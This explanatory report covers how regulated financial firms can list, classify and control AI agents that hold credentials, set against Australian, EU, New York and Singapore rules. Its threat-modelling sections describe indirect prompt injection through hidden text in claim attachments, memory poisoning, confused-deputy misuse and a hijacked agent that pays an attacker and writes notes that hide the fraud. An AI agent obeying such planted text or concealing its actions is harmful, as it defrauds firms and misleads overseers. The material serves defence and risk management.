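# AI agents that hold credentials in regulated firms: access control, supplier duties and insider risk

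## What AI agents, credentials and security rules for regulated firms are

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human supervision. A chatbot can draft a letter for a person to send, while an agent can also look up the address and send the letter itself. To do this inside a company, the agent needs credentials to access the company's systems. A credential is anything that proves an identity or a right of access to a system, such as a password, a key or a certificate. A token is a credential that a system accepts in place of a password, for a limited time and purpose.

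Regulated firms are banks, insurers, pension funds and similar firms whose security a financial regulator supervises. They have started to use agents in fraud detection, customer service and back-office work, according to The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026), which covered a warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. It is harder to establish how many agents there are and how much they do unaided. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise scepticism about claims of AI adoption, partly because nobody has a clear definition to measure against.

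### What an agent consists of

Cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly describe the parts of an AI agent in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The main part is a model, usually a large language model, which is a program that takes in text and produces text. The model can call tools, which are functions such as searching a database or sending an email. Most tools work through another system's application programming interface (API), the set of commands one program uses to operate another. The agent also has a memory, which stores notes from earlier steps or tasks, and access to outside sources of data. Its permissions determine what other systems will let it do.

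A model can only return text unless it has tools, and those tools only work if they have permissions. So the harm an agent could cause depends heavily on what the firm has connected it to. *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a research paper from the Dubai financial regulator (DFSA), treats access and the controls on an agent's actions as factors alongside the model's capability. The Australian Signals Directorate says more bluntly that the privileges a firm assigns to an agent directly determine the level of risk.

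### One claim, from email to payment

Consider a hypothetical Australian insurer with a claims agent. The agent reads claimants' emails and attachments, looks up their policies and handles 200 claims a day. It pays about 20 of them without any person reviewing the decision, at up to A$2,000 each. On a typical day, then, up to A$40,000 leaves the insurer without anyone having looked at the claims, which comes to A$10 million over 250 working days. (The A$2,000 is a limit. The 20 only describes the usual mix of claims.)

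An outside provider hosts the model. In security rules, the provider is a third party (the firm's supplier), and a cloud company that rents computers to the provider is a fourth party (the supplier's own supplier).

Suppose a claimant emails to say that a storm brought down her fence, and attaches a photograph and a repairer's quote for A$1,400. The agent's software fetches the email using its credential for the claims mailbox. It then assembles a single text containing the insurer's standing instructions (settle claims within the policy terms, pass anything unusual or above A$2,000 to a claims officer), a list of the available tools, the email and the contents of the attachments. The software sends this text to the provider, along with a key that identifies the insurer as a customer.

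The model outputs a request to use a tool that looks up the policy number. The model has no connection to the policy system, so the software around it makes the call and presents a token. The policy system checks the token and returns the record. The software adds the record to the text and sends it all back to the model, which outputs another request, perhaps for the claimant's earlier claims. After a few rounds, the model requests the payment tool and supplies an amount and an account number. The software presents a credential to the payments system, which pays out A$1,400 if it accepts the credential. The agent then files a note and emails the claimant.

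By this point the software has used four credentials (for the mailbox, the model provider, the policy system and the payments system), and no person has used any. The model chose each step based on what it had read so far, rather than following a sequence someone had written in advance.

Whether an insurer should run such an agent at all is debatable. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The insurer could argue that any single A$2,000 payment is low-risk, but it would struggle to describe a file of claims as non-sensitive.

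### How an agent differs from a person and from ordinary software

When the request for A$1,400 reaches the payments system, the system makes two checks. Authentication checks identity by tying the request to a principal, which is a person or program that the system recognises as a distinct identity and to which it can grant access. Authorisation checks whether that principal may make payments and whether A$1,400 is within its limit. A valid credential satisfies authentication, and the permissions that the insurer has attached to the account decide authorisation, but neither check examines the reason for the request.

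Programs have had their own accounts for decades. These are usually service accounts, such as one for the program that sends out renewal notices every night. Service accounts and agents' accounts are both non-human identities, meaning identities that belong to software rather than to a person. A firm may therefore be inclined to treat an agent as just another program and give it a service account.

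The code behind a service account is often what keeps it safe. The renewal program may have permission to read and alter every customer record because someone set it up in a hurry, but its code only ever reads names and dates. An agent chooses its actions at run time, so it may use any permission its account has, including excess ones that a service account's code would never use. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that even identical prompts can lead to different actions, because a model's output is partly random and the surrounding text changes. Agents therefore make least privilege more important. Under this old rule of computer security, each principal gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it.

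The other big difference is how the two handle text from outsiders. Barring a programming error, the renewal program treats a customer's name as a name, whatever it spells. A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text, and can't reliably tell them apart. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text where an AI model will read it and follow it as if it were an instruction from its user. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email whose text causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Every message in the claims mailbox comes from outside the insurer. If an attack in one of them succeeds, the insurer has a hijacked agent, which carries out an attacker's instructions while still holding its own valid credentials. Its payment requests would pass authentication, and those under A$2,000 would also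 pass authorisation.

A human claims officer also reads strangers' emails and falls for tricks. But she logs in with a password and perhaps a code from her phone, handles far fewer than 200 claims a day, may ask a colleague about an odd one, and answers to an employer for what she approves. The agent's credentials are stored and can be used at any hour. An agent has something like an employee's discretion, together with a program's speed and stored keys, but a firm's existing controls tend to be designed for either employees or programs. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly says that governance mechanisms designed for human actors do not always work for agents.

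Delegation, which means giving an agent the right to act for a person within stated limits, complicates matters further. If the claims officer tells the agent to clear her queue while she is at lunch, the payments system may receive a request from the officer's account, from the agent's account, or from the agent's account with a record that it is acting for the officer. The money moves the same way in each case, but what the insurer can find out afterwards is quite different.

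### The four sets of rules

In Australia, *Prudential Standard CPS 234 Information Security* (2018) binds banks, general and life insurers, private health insurers and the trustees of superannuation (pension) funds. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises these industries, made the standard under five Acts of Parliament, so it has legal force. It took effect on 1 July 2019, with up to a further year for information assets (broadly, data and the technology that handles it) held by third parties. The standard is short, at 36 paragraphs, and mostly sets outcomes. A firm's controls must be "commensurate with" the threats it faces and the importance of what they protect, and the board is ultimately responsible. The standard does not mention AI, passwords or user accounts.

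CPS 234 defines an information security incident broadly, as an actual or potential compromise of an information asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people or systems have access. Integrity means that the asset is complete, accurate, up to date and free from unauthorised change or usage. Availability means that the asset is accessible and usable when the firm needs it. Because potential compromises count, the insurer would plausibly have had an incident if the claims agent obeyed a planted instruction, even if the payment then failed for an unrelated reason.

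The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is a regulation, so it binds firms in every member state without national legislation. It has applied since 17 January 2025 to about twenty kinds of financial firm, including banks, insurers, investment firms, payment companies and many pension institutions. It is far more detailed than CPS 234, especially with the technical standards that the European Commission has adopted under it. Under DORA, European authorities can also designate a technology supplier as critical and then oversee it directly.

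New York's rule is Part 500 of Title 23 of the state's regulations, issued by the New York State Department of Financial Services. It binds firms that operate under a licence, charter or similar approval under the state's banking, insurance or financial services laws, with lighter duties for small firms. It has been in force since 1 March 2017, and the department amended it heavily in November 2023. The last new requirements took effect on 1 November 2025. Part 500 names some of the controls firms must use, while CPS 234 leaves the choice to the firm. One of these controls is multi-factor authentication, which means proving an identity with at least two different kinds of evidence.

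Singapore's text is the newest of the four and the only one about AI. On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, after a consultation that ran from November 2025 to January 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* lists AI agents among those forms. None of the guidelines are in effect yet. The parts on oversight and risk management systems start on 7 October 2027, and those on controls over the AI life cycle start a year later. MAS also plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026). The guidelines set out what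 supervisors expect. Departing from them is not an offence, but MAS can count it against a firm when it assesses the firm's risk.

### What APRA found

APRA has no separate standard for AI. On 30 April 2026 it wrote to every firm it supervises with its findings from a late-2025 review of selected large banks, insurers and superannuation trustees. The review covered 11 firms, according to *‘Fight fire with fire’* (Suljanovic, 2026). APRA (2026) reported that all of them were adopting AI and that many firms were already trialling or introducing it in software engineering, loan processing, customer service and claims triage, so the hypothetical insurer is not far ahead of real ones.

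On access, APRA found that identity and access management had "not yet adjusted to nonhuman actors such as AI agents". Identity and access management is how a firm creates accounts, decides what each may do, and removes them when they are no longer needed. The finding takes up one sentence in a longer list of security concerns. APRA did not say how many firms it applied to or what was missing, for example whether agents were using staff accounts or held permissions that nobody had reviewed. The finding is good evidence that the problem exists at some of the country's best-resourced institutions, but it gives little indication of how serious the problem is. Smaller firms with fewer security staff are probably no further along, although they may also run fewer agents.

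There has been little sign of improvement since. In November 2026, APRA's John Lonsdale said that two of the regulator's three concerns about AI had escalated (Wood, 2026, *Regulator says AI threat has worsened and governance still lags*).

In its media release about the letter, APRA said it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage" and tied its expectations to the existing prudential standards. Those expectations include strong management of privileged access (accounts with unusual power over systems or money), controls over "agentic and autonomous workflows", and human involvement in high-risk decisions. Firms that fail to control their AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity can expect stronger supervisory action and, where appropriate, enforcement. The insurer must therefore satisfy a 2018 standard that does not mention agents, and APRA has said it will check.

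APRA criticised firms for treating AI risk as "just another technology", while the Australian Signals Directorate describes AI systems as fundamentally IT systems and wants organisations to secure them within their existing frameworks. The two positions are compatible, though a firm could easily take in only the second. The claims agent belongs in the same registers, access reviews and incident plans as the insurer's other systems, but entries written for a service account or a claims officer will not describe it accurately.

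## Listing and classifying the agent and its credentials

A firm needs a record of each agent before it can review the agent's access. It also needs to assess how much harm each agent could do, because under CPS 234 the strength of its controls depends on that assessment. Both tasks depend on the standard's central term, "information asset", so the insurer first has to work out which parts of its claims agent the term covers.

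### What counts as an information asset

In CPS 234, APRA defines an information asset as "information and information technology, including software, hardware and data", whether on paper or in electronic form. The program that fetches emails and calls tools is software. The insurer stores the agent's standing instructions and list of tools as text or settings, so they count as information. The agent's memory is data about claimants. The model is also software, and the duty to classify applies even when a supplier manages the asset.

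The standard never mentions credentials, but a password or key is a short piece of data, which is enough to meet its definition of an information asset. APRA's practice guide to the standard, *CPG 234 Information Security* (2019), also gives encryption keys as an example of information assets with a firm's highest sensitivity rating, though the guide creates no enforceable duties of its own. The claims agent's payments credential may not strictly be an encryption key, but anyone who copies it could make payments with it, so it seems to deserve no less care.

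APRA deliberately set no minimum size for the assets that firms must classify. In many of the 39 submissions to its 2018 consultation on the standard, respondents asked APRA to cover only "material" assets, and some objected that classifying everything would be onerous and costly. APRA rejected the idea in its response, *Information security* (2018), because an attacker can use an apparently immaterial asset to compromise a more important one. Suppose the insurer also has a trial agent that sorts the claims mailbox by urgency and makes no payments. It belongs on the list because it reads strangers' emails and holds a credential for a mailbox full of bank details.

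### An asset that also holds access

Firms tend to keep one list of the things they protect and another of the people who may use them, and an agent belongs on both.

Attachment C of APRA's practice guide, which deals with identity and access, describes firms granting access to users, to special purpose system accounts and to "information assets such as services and other software". The first step is to determine "who or what" is requesting access. APRA also expects firms to issue, verify, revoke and audit credentials for software as well as for people, and to identify users and information assets uniquely so that logs show which of them did what. Under this guidance, the claims agent is therefore both an information asset that the insurer must protect and a principal that the insurer allows to use other information assets.

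The two roles affect each other. If someone alters a sentence in the standing instructions, the insurer loses the integrity of a text file, and an account with payment rights behaves differently even though nobody has changed the account itself.

The rest of Attachment C fits an agent less well. It describes authentication factors as something an individual knows, has or is. An agent has no fingerprint, and two secrets stored on the same computer are hardly independent proofs. Attachment C also ties the removal of access to a change of role or the end of employment, but the personnel system records no such event when a team stops using an agent. APRA also wants stronger authentication for high-risk activities such as transferring funds to third parties and creating new payees, both of which the claims agent may do several times a day.

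### How DORA and Part 500 draw the lines

The European Union uses two terms in DORA where APRA uses one. An information asset is "a collection of information, either tangible or intangible, that is worth protecting". An information and communication technology (ICT) asset is software or hardware in the network and information systems that the firm uses. The claims agent's program would be an ICT asset, and its memory and credentials would be information assets.

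The agent's standing instructions are hard to classify. They are a page of English, so on a plain reading they are information, but they also function as a program, since changing "above A$2,000" to "above A$20,000" changes which claims the agent tries to pay by itself. The classification matters because the record-keeping duties in the European Union's technical standards under DORA apply to ICT assets. A firm that files the instructions as a document could keep a careful record of the agent's code but no such record of its instructions. It is safer to treat the instructions as part of the ICT asset.

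On 18 December 2025, Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, issued guidance on managing ICT risks from AI, mainly for banks and for insurers under the EU's Solvency II rules (Regulation Tomorrow, *BaFin issues guidance on ICT risks associated with the use of AI*, 2025). In *ICT risks when using AI*, Baker Tilly interprets the guidance as making AI a concrete ICT asset subject to DORA's strict requirements.

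The main terms in Part 500 are "information system", which means an organised set of electronic information resources, and "nonpublic information", which includes health details and names combined with account numbers. It has no general term for an asset. If the insurer held a New York licence, the agent would be an information system or part of one, and much of its memory would be nonpublic information.

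Access rules are harder to apply to an AI agent. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) defines an authorised user as "any employee, contractor, agent or other person" who takes part in the firm's business and has authority to use its systems and data. "Agent" here means someone who acts for the firm, such as an insurance agent, rather than an AI agent. The phrase "or other person" confirms this, because the rule defines a person as an individual or an entity such as a company. The AI claims agent is neither, so it is not an authorised user.

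That affects other duties in Part 500. Firms must monitor the activity of authorised users, and must use multi-factor authentication for "any individual" who accesses their systems. Read literally, neither duty covers the claims agent. Another provision limits access privileges to those necessary for "the user's job". The rule doesn't define "user", so the department could argue that it includes software, although the word "job" fits software poorly. The firm must still cover the agent in its risk assessment and protect the information the agent handles.

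New York's definition of a privileged account does cover software, because it includes service accounts as well as user accounts. The account must be able to perform "security-relevant functions" that ordinary users may not, such as adding other accounts or changing a system's configuration. An agent that resets staff passwords would qualify. The claims agent probably wouldn't, because paying a claim is a business function, even though it is the agent's most dangerous power. A firm that reserved its closest scrutiny for privileged accounts could therefore leave out the claims agent.

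### What to record

In its April 2026 letter, APRA expects firms to keep "an inventory of AI tooling and AI use cases", but it doesn't list what each entry should contain. The European Union's DORA technical standards require firms to record each ICT asset's unique identifier, location, classification, owner, the business functions it supports, recovery requirements, any exposure to outside networks, links to other assets, and the dates when supplier support ends. The New York State Department of Financial Services requires fewer details (owner, location, classification, support expiry and recovery time), and this duty took effect on 1 November 2025, according to ComplianceForge's *NY DFS 23 NYCRR 500 Compliance*.

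Neither list has a field for the tools an agent can call or for its permissions. A firm has to add these fields itself. The entry for the claims agent might look like this.

| What to record | Entry for the claims agent |
|---|---|
| Identifier and purpose | A unique name; settles claims within policy terms |
| Owner | The head of claims, by name, with a technical contact |
| Model | Provider, model version, cloud company, and the date support for that version ends |
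| Software and instructions | Current version of each, where the insurer keeps them, and who may change them |
| Memory | What it holds, where, and for how long |
| Tools | Read and send email, look up policies and earlier claims, pay, file a note |
| Credentials | Separate linked entries for the mailbox, model provider, policy system and payments system |
| Systems reached | Mailbox (read and send), policy system (read and add notes), payments system (pay up to A$2,000) |
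| Outside exposure | Reads emails and attachments from anyone |
| Rating and review | Criticality, sensitivity, date of last review and what would trigger another |

The owner should come from the business. APRA describes the typical owner of an information asset as someone in the business function that depends on it most. The head of claims is better placed than an engineer to know whether A$2,000 is still the right limit, or whether anyone still needs the agent. The technical contact is there because she may know little about tokens.

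Each credential gets its own entry in the inventory because credentials and agents have different lifetimes. If the insurer retires the agent and deletes a single combined entry, the payments credential may keep working without appearing in the inventory. The entry should show which system issued the credential, where the insurer stores it, when it starts and expires, which programs use it and who can revoke it. It should never contain the secret itself, because anyone who could read the inventory could then use the credential. The DORA standards require a register of certificates, at least for ICT assets that support critical or important functions, but passwords and many API keys are not certificates, so that register would miss some of what an agent holds.

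Firms probably already have a database for this information. According to APRA, they typically use a configuration management database, which records information assets and how they relate to each other. These relationships are especially useful for agents because, if an alert from the payments system identifies a stolen credential, someone needs to find out quickly which agents use it.

### Finding agents that nobody approved

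APRA's review of large firms raised concerns about staff using AI tools outside approved controls. In many cases, the firms had little to prevent this beyond written policy or checks after the fact. APRA gave no count of these tools and didn't separate agents from chatbots, and there seems to be no good independent estimate of how common unapproved agents are.

APRA's 2019 practice guide has a section on software that staff build or configure for themselves, such as spreadsheets, local databases and "user administered software". APRA expects firms to have a policy on when staff may do this and a process to find and classify the results. Any such software that is critical to the business or processes sensitive data should go through the same controls as other software. An agent that a claims officer builds for her own work fits this description reasonably well, but unlike a spreadsheet, which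 generally does nothing until someone opens it, the agent could keep sending emails when she isn't using it.

Suppose an employee connects an online AI assistant to her mailbox and gives it her login for the policy system, so that it can draft replies overnight. The DORA standards require measures to ensure that only authorised software is installed on a firm's systems and devices, but she has not installed anything. The policy system records the assistant's lookups under her name, and there is no new account for anyone to notice.

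A search for such agents therefore has to use several kinds of evidence:

- Records of access grants. Email and document systems usually keep a list of the outside applications that staff have allowed to connect to their accounts. The officer's mailbox connection should appear there.
- Lists of service accounts and API keys, with the date each was created and last used. These reveal agents that have their own credentials, but not one that borrows a person's login.
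- Network traffic to known model providers. This catches programs running on the firm's own computers and misses agents that run entirely in an outside company's cloud.
- Unusual patterns in people's accounts, such as 300 policy lookups between midnight and 4 a.m. APRA's guide already recommends comparing users with a baseline of normal activity.
- Invoices and expense claims for AI subscriptions.

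Some agents arrive without staff setting them up. APRA found that suppliers increasingly embed AI in software, platforms and developer tools. A product the insurer approved three years ago may gain an agent in an update, with whatever access the product already had. The insurer should therefore ask suppliers about new agent features and check the administrator settings of its larger systems.

Staff will also tell a firm a lot about the agents they have built if they won't get into trouble for it. The firm could give them a month to register these agents and promise that security staff will help make them safe, which may well uncover agents that no scan would find. The firm still needs technical restrictions afterwards, because APRA criticised firms for relying on policy.

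### Matching the list to what is running

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that firms keep a trusted registry of agents and periodically reconcile it with the agents that are live. This works best by comparing credentials, because the systems that accept them can usually report which ones are active. The Directorate also recommends that systems refuse any agent missing from the registry.

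Suppose the insurer's inventory lists 12 agents with 40 credentials between them. Its systems show 47 active credentials that belong to agents or that nobody can immediately explain. Thirty-eight of these match the inventory and nine don't. The other two credentials in the inventory are no longer active.

The nine credentials need attention first. Investigation might show that five belong to ordinary programs, three are left over from a trial that ended in March, and one belongs to an agent that the marketing team built. The insurer would then record the five as service accounts, revoke the three, and either give the marketing agent an owner and a rating or shut it down. The two inactive credentials are less urgent, but someone should check whether an agent has stopped working or has switched to a credential that isn't on the list.

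The 38 matches may also have problems. The claims agent may still have its four credentials, but a developer may have given it a new tool, or the limit on its payments account may now be A$5,000. A useful comparison therefore covers tools and permissions as well as names.

APRA's guide suggests reviewing classifications at least once a year and whenever there is a material change, while the New York State Department of Financial Services requires firms to set how often they update and validate the inventory. A year is too long between reviews of agents, which staff can create in an afternoon. The DORA standards already require automated vulnerability scans at least weekly for ICT assets that support critical or important functions, and a weekly automated comparison of credentials would be reasonable too. Weekly checks are still too slow for the temporary sub-agents that some agents create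 for a single task, so for those the insurer could record the parent agent, the kinds of sub-agent it may create and the most access any of them can receive.

### Rating the claims agent

Paragraph 20 of CPS 234 requires a firm to classify its information assets by criticality and sensitivity. APRA defines criticality as the potential impact of a loss of availability, and sensitivity as the potential impact of a loss of confidentiality or integrity. The rating must reflect how much an incident affecting the asset could harm the firm or its customers, financially or otherwise. APRA doesn't prescribe a scale, so suppose the insurer uses four levels: low, medium, high and very high.

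| Part of the agent | Criticality | Sensitivity | Main reason for the sensitivity rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox credential | Medium | High | Opens claimants' emails, including bank and medical details |
| Policy system token | Medium | High | Opens customers' policy records |
| Payments credential | Medium | High | Can send money to outside accounts |
| Model provider key | Medium | Medium | A thief could run up charges in the insurer's name |
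| Standing instructions | Medium | High | A small change could alter which claims the agent pays |
| Memory | Low | Medium | Holds brief notes about claimants |

Criticality is medium because claims officers could take over for a day or two if the agent stopped, provided the insurer still employs enough of them. The rating should go up after a large storm or redundancies in the claims department, because the same outage would then do more harm.

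The sensitivity rating should be based on what the credential permits, because an attacker would change how the agent usually uses it. The usual maximum of A$40,000 a day assumes 20 unreviewed payments, but nothing described so far limits a hijacked agent to 20. If it paid all 200 of a day's claims at the per-payment limit, the insurer would lose A$400,000. The loss could be higher if the payments system doesn't check that each payment belongs to a real claim.

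The insurer can now rate the agent as a whole. Where a firm treats several components as one asset, APRA expects the combined asset to take the highest ratings among its components, so the agent rates medium for criticality and high for sensitivity. The credential that opens the payments system is a component of the agent, although the payments system is not. APRA also advises firms to identify assets that are not critical or sensitive in themselves but could be used to compromise others that are. Both points support starting from the rule that an agent's sensitivity rating should be at least as high as that of the most sensitive system it can reach. Otherwise the insurer would have strong controls on the payments system and weaker ones on an agent that can operate it.

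The rule can rate an agent with narrow access too highly. An agent that can only read branch opening hours from a very sensitive database doesn't put the whole database at risk, so the insurer can reasonably rate it lower, provided the database itself enforces the restriction. An instruction to read only opening hours isn't enough, because prompt injection could override it. The insurer should also rate criticality separately. If the claims agent stops, the payments system keeps running, so the agent needn't take on that system's criticality. But if a hijacked agent could bring the payments system down, that harm would follow from a loss of the agent's integrity and should count towards its sensitivity.

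An agent's combined access can justify a higher sensitivity rating than any of its credentials would receive alone. Someone who stole only the payments credential could send money, but the payment would have no claim behind it, and a routine check might expose it. A hijacked claims agent could look up a real policy, pay against it, file a plausible note and email the claimant. It could therefore commit the fraud and produce much of the paperwork that would normally reveal it. Firms usually divide such steps among several people for this reason. The insurer should rate the agent's sensitivity as very high, one level above its highest-rated credential. Adding access to public weather data wouldn't raise the rating, because it wouldn't create a new way to complete a transaction or reveal anything confidential.

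The weather tool's own rating is a separate question, because the agent reads whatever text the tool returns. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, whose permissions the organisation checked only when it first deployed the agent. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's privileges, and can then change contracts and approve payments without setting off alerts. Each step is plausible, which is a good reason to rate a tool partly by the agents that rely on it, and to repeat the rating whenever an agent gains a tool.

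Giving an agent a lower sensitivity rating does not reduce its risk, but firms may be tempted to avoid a very high rating because CPS 234 requires stronger controls and more demanding testing for more sensitive assets. For assets with the highest rating, the practice guide also recommends a two-person rule, so that no one can act on them alone. If the insurer applied this rule to every payment, there would be little point in having the agent. The insurer could instead apply it to changes in the agent's instructions, tools and credentials, and limit payments by other means.

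### Whether the existing categories are enough

APRA calls its framework "technology and vendor agnostic", which fits the Australian Signals Directorate's preference for existing frameworks. Germany's BaFin similarly wants firms to embed AI systems fully in their existing ICT governance, testing and supplier frameworks, according to Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026).

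Australian lawyers disagree about how much APRA's letter added. Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), in *APRA's AI letter*, argue that the letter's expectations go "materially beyond" the wording of the standards on risk management, operational risk and information security. They also warn that firms are open to criticism if they extended their existing frameworks to AI without rethinking the underlying assumptions. Corrs Chambers Westgarth, in *AI governance*, argues that the letter leaves the nature of firms' obligations under CPS 230 (operational risk) and CPS 234 (information security) unchanged, although what those standards require in practice may change. Both views come from law firms that sell advice, so neither firm has much incentive to tell clients that nothing has changed.

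The two positions are close on the inventory. CPS 234 doesn't require a firm to list its AI use cases. Paragraph 20 does in effect require a list of agents, because a firm has to know what software it has in order to classify it. But a use case isn't an information asset. If the insurer used one agent for both storm claims and complaints, it would have one asset and two use cases, and a list of use cases is requested only in the letter. Nixon and colleagues are right about the wording, and Corrs Chambers Westgarth is right that a letter doesn't amend a standard. The insurer's supervisors will expect to see the inventory in either case.

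One argument for rules specific to agents is that some existing rules fit them poorly, as described above, particularly in New York, where the duty to monitor authorised users doesn't literally cover agents. The Australian Signals Directorate also acknowledges that the relevant standards are immature. A broad definition of an asset covers agents but leaves each firm to decide what to record about them.

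Separate rules for agents would have to define an agent. Alexander and Xiao found no clear definition even of AI adoption, and a firm that disliked the new duties could argue that its product was merely automation. CPS 234 avoids that argument because the claims agent's software is an information asset whatever the insurer calls it. APRA found that most of the firms it reviewed accepted that the existing standards apply to AI risk, but that few had put governance into practice, so the lack of a legal category does not seem to be what holds Australian firms back.

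CPS 234 is adequate for listing and classifying agents, and more detailed guidance on what to record would help more than a new standard. Part 500 has a gap in its wording. The New York department could close most of it by including software in the definition of an authorised user, and the power to move money in the definition of a privileged account.

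## Finding the ways an attacker can use the agent's access

The very high rating assumes that an outsider could use the claims agent to harm the insurer. Threat modelling means working out who might attack a system, what steps they would take, and which control would stop each step. Under CPS 234, a firm's controls should match the threats it faces, so the insurer needs its own account of those threats. APRA's April 2026 letter is a starting point. It lists prompt injection, data leakage, insecure integrations and the manipulation of autonomous agents among the common attack pathways, but doesn't explain how any of them works.

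### Tracing paths from text to action

A firm can list every source of text the agent reads, every credential it holds and every action it can take, and then trace how text from each source could lead to an action. The insurer's inventory already covers the credentials and most of the actions. The sources of text take more thought because the insurer has to work out who can write to each one.

| What the claims agent reads | Who can put text there |
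|---|---|
| Emails and attachments | Anyone who knows the address |
| Policy records | Staff, brokers, and customers who fill in online forms |
| Earlier claims and file notes | Claimants, staff and the agent itself |
| Its own memory | The agent, based on whatever it has read |
| Results from outside tools, such as a weather service | The tool's supplier, and anyone who breaks into the supplier |
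| Messages from the trial agent that sorts the mailbox | The trial agent, which also reads strangers' emails |
| Standing instructions | Whoever has permission to edit them |

Three of the agent's actions change something outside the model: paying, sending email and filing a note. The software puts everything into a single text, so words from any of the seven sources could influence any of the three actions, which makes 21 paths. The insurer can rank them by how easily a stranger can write to the source and how much harm the action could do. Three paths near the top would be:

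- Text in an attachment leads the agent to use its payments credential, and the money goes to the attacker's account.
- Text in an attachment leads the agent to look up another customer and email her details to the attacker. No money moves, so nothing in the payments system would reveal it.
- A customer types text into an online form, and the insurer's software copies it into the policy record. Weeks later the agent reads it while handling an ordinary claim, and an investigator who checks that day's emails finds nothing wrong.

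Someone who copies the payments credential can send requests to the payments system themselves, without using any of these paths. So for each credential, the insurer should also ask where it is stored and who can access it there.

### Prompt injection through documents

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into a conversation with the model. In an indirect one, the attacker puts the instructions in a document, email or web page and waits for an agent to read them. Developers have made more progress against direct injection. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 found few failures when attacks came through chat and more when they came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

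In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards body NIST, describes this mixing of instructions and data as the latest form of an old computer security problem.

Suppose an attacker buys a cheap policy and claims for a small repair. The repairer's quote looks normal on a screen, but the file also contains text that a person would be unlikely to notice. The agent's software extracts all the text, so the model receives instructions from both the insurer and the attacker, all in plain English. If it follows the attacker's, it requests the payment tool with an account number the attacker chose. The software then presents the agent's credential as usual, and the payments system sends the money to that account.

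The most dangerous injected actions resemble the agent's normal work. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) built the attack scenarios in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* on this principle. In one, an agent sorting a user's email marks a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user misses it. Most of the scenarios also required the agent's final message to the user to give no sign of the attack. The claims agent could hide an attack in the same way, because it writes both the file note and the email to the claimant.

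An injection can outlast the task that introduced it if the agent saves the text to memory. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested rules planted in the files that agents keep between sessions, including rules meant to steal credentials. In one case Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a planted rule and refused to follow it, but left the user to decide whether to delete it. The rule therefore stayed in memory, and the model would have to recognise it again in later sessions. An insurer that finds an injection should search the agent's memory as well as the mailbox.

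### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the underlying problem in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. His example was a compiler (a program that turns a programmer's text into runnable software) on a commercial computer that many customers shared. The compiler could write files in the directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the company's billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and one of them gave it the name of the billing file. That user had no right to alter the file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

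A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority to do something they are not authorised to do themselves. In Hardy's example, a compiler acted partly on its own authority and partly on the user's, but it could not specify to the operating system which authority applied to a particular file. His remedy was for users to pass the compiler a file reference that carried its own permission, because they could not pass on access they did not have.

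The claims agent is in the same position as the compiler. A claimant can't make payments, but the agent can, and it reads what the claimant writes. The agent is also much easier to confuse, because a claimant can write anything, whereas Hardy's user could only choose a file name.

An attacker can turn an agent into a confused deputy without using hidden text. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs software updates and can write to any file on company computers. A malicious employee asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it and nothing checks whether the employee belongs to the IT group that may delete logs. A filter that looks for suspicious documents would not help, because the employee makes the request directly.

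### Why the log can look legitimate

The Australian Signals Directorate's hypothetical procurement agent, which an attacker reaches through a low-risk tool, is another confused deputy. Over time, other agents come to rely on its outputs and trust its actions. The attacker sends it carefully worded requests, and the agent takes actions that an ordinary user could not. Because it acts under its own trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate and the organisation takes longer to notice the attack.

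The same thing would happen at the insurer if the hijacked claims agent paid A$1,850 to an attacker at 10:42. The payments log would show that the claims agent authenticated, that the amount was under its limit and that the claim was open. A file note would give storm damage as the reason. A legitimate payment would leave the same entries. The log would accurately record which principal made the request, but not who caused the agent to make it, which the insurer needs to know.

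To find that out, an investigator needs the text the model read before it requested the payment. If the insurer keeps that text, a search for the account number should lead to the attachment it came from. Records the agent can't change are useful too, such as the bank details the customer gave when she bought the policy. Having a person read everything afterwards is a weak safeguard because, as Dziemian and colleagues point out, agents' histories are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. The insurer would do better to compare account numbers automatically before each payment.

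### Stealing a credential and hijacking its holder

The payments system receives a valid credential whether an attacker has stolen it or hijacked the agent that holds it, but different controls stop each attack.

| | Stolen credential | Hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker has | A copy of the key | A way to put text in front of the agent |
| Model trained to resist injection | No effect, because the thief never uses the model | Blocks some attacks |
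| Credential works only from the agent's own computer | Blocks most misuse | No effect |
| Replacing the credential | Locks the thief out | No effect, because the agent receives the new one |
| Removing the planted text | No effect | Ends that attack |
| Lower payment limit | Reduces the loss | Reduces the loss |

The Australian Signals Directorate says keys are easiest to steal when they never change, when several agents share them or when they are poorly protected. Sharing also slows the response to a theft, because replacing a key that five agents use interrupts all five.

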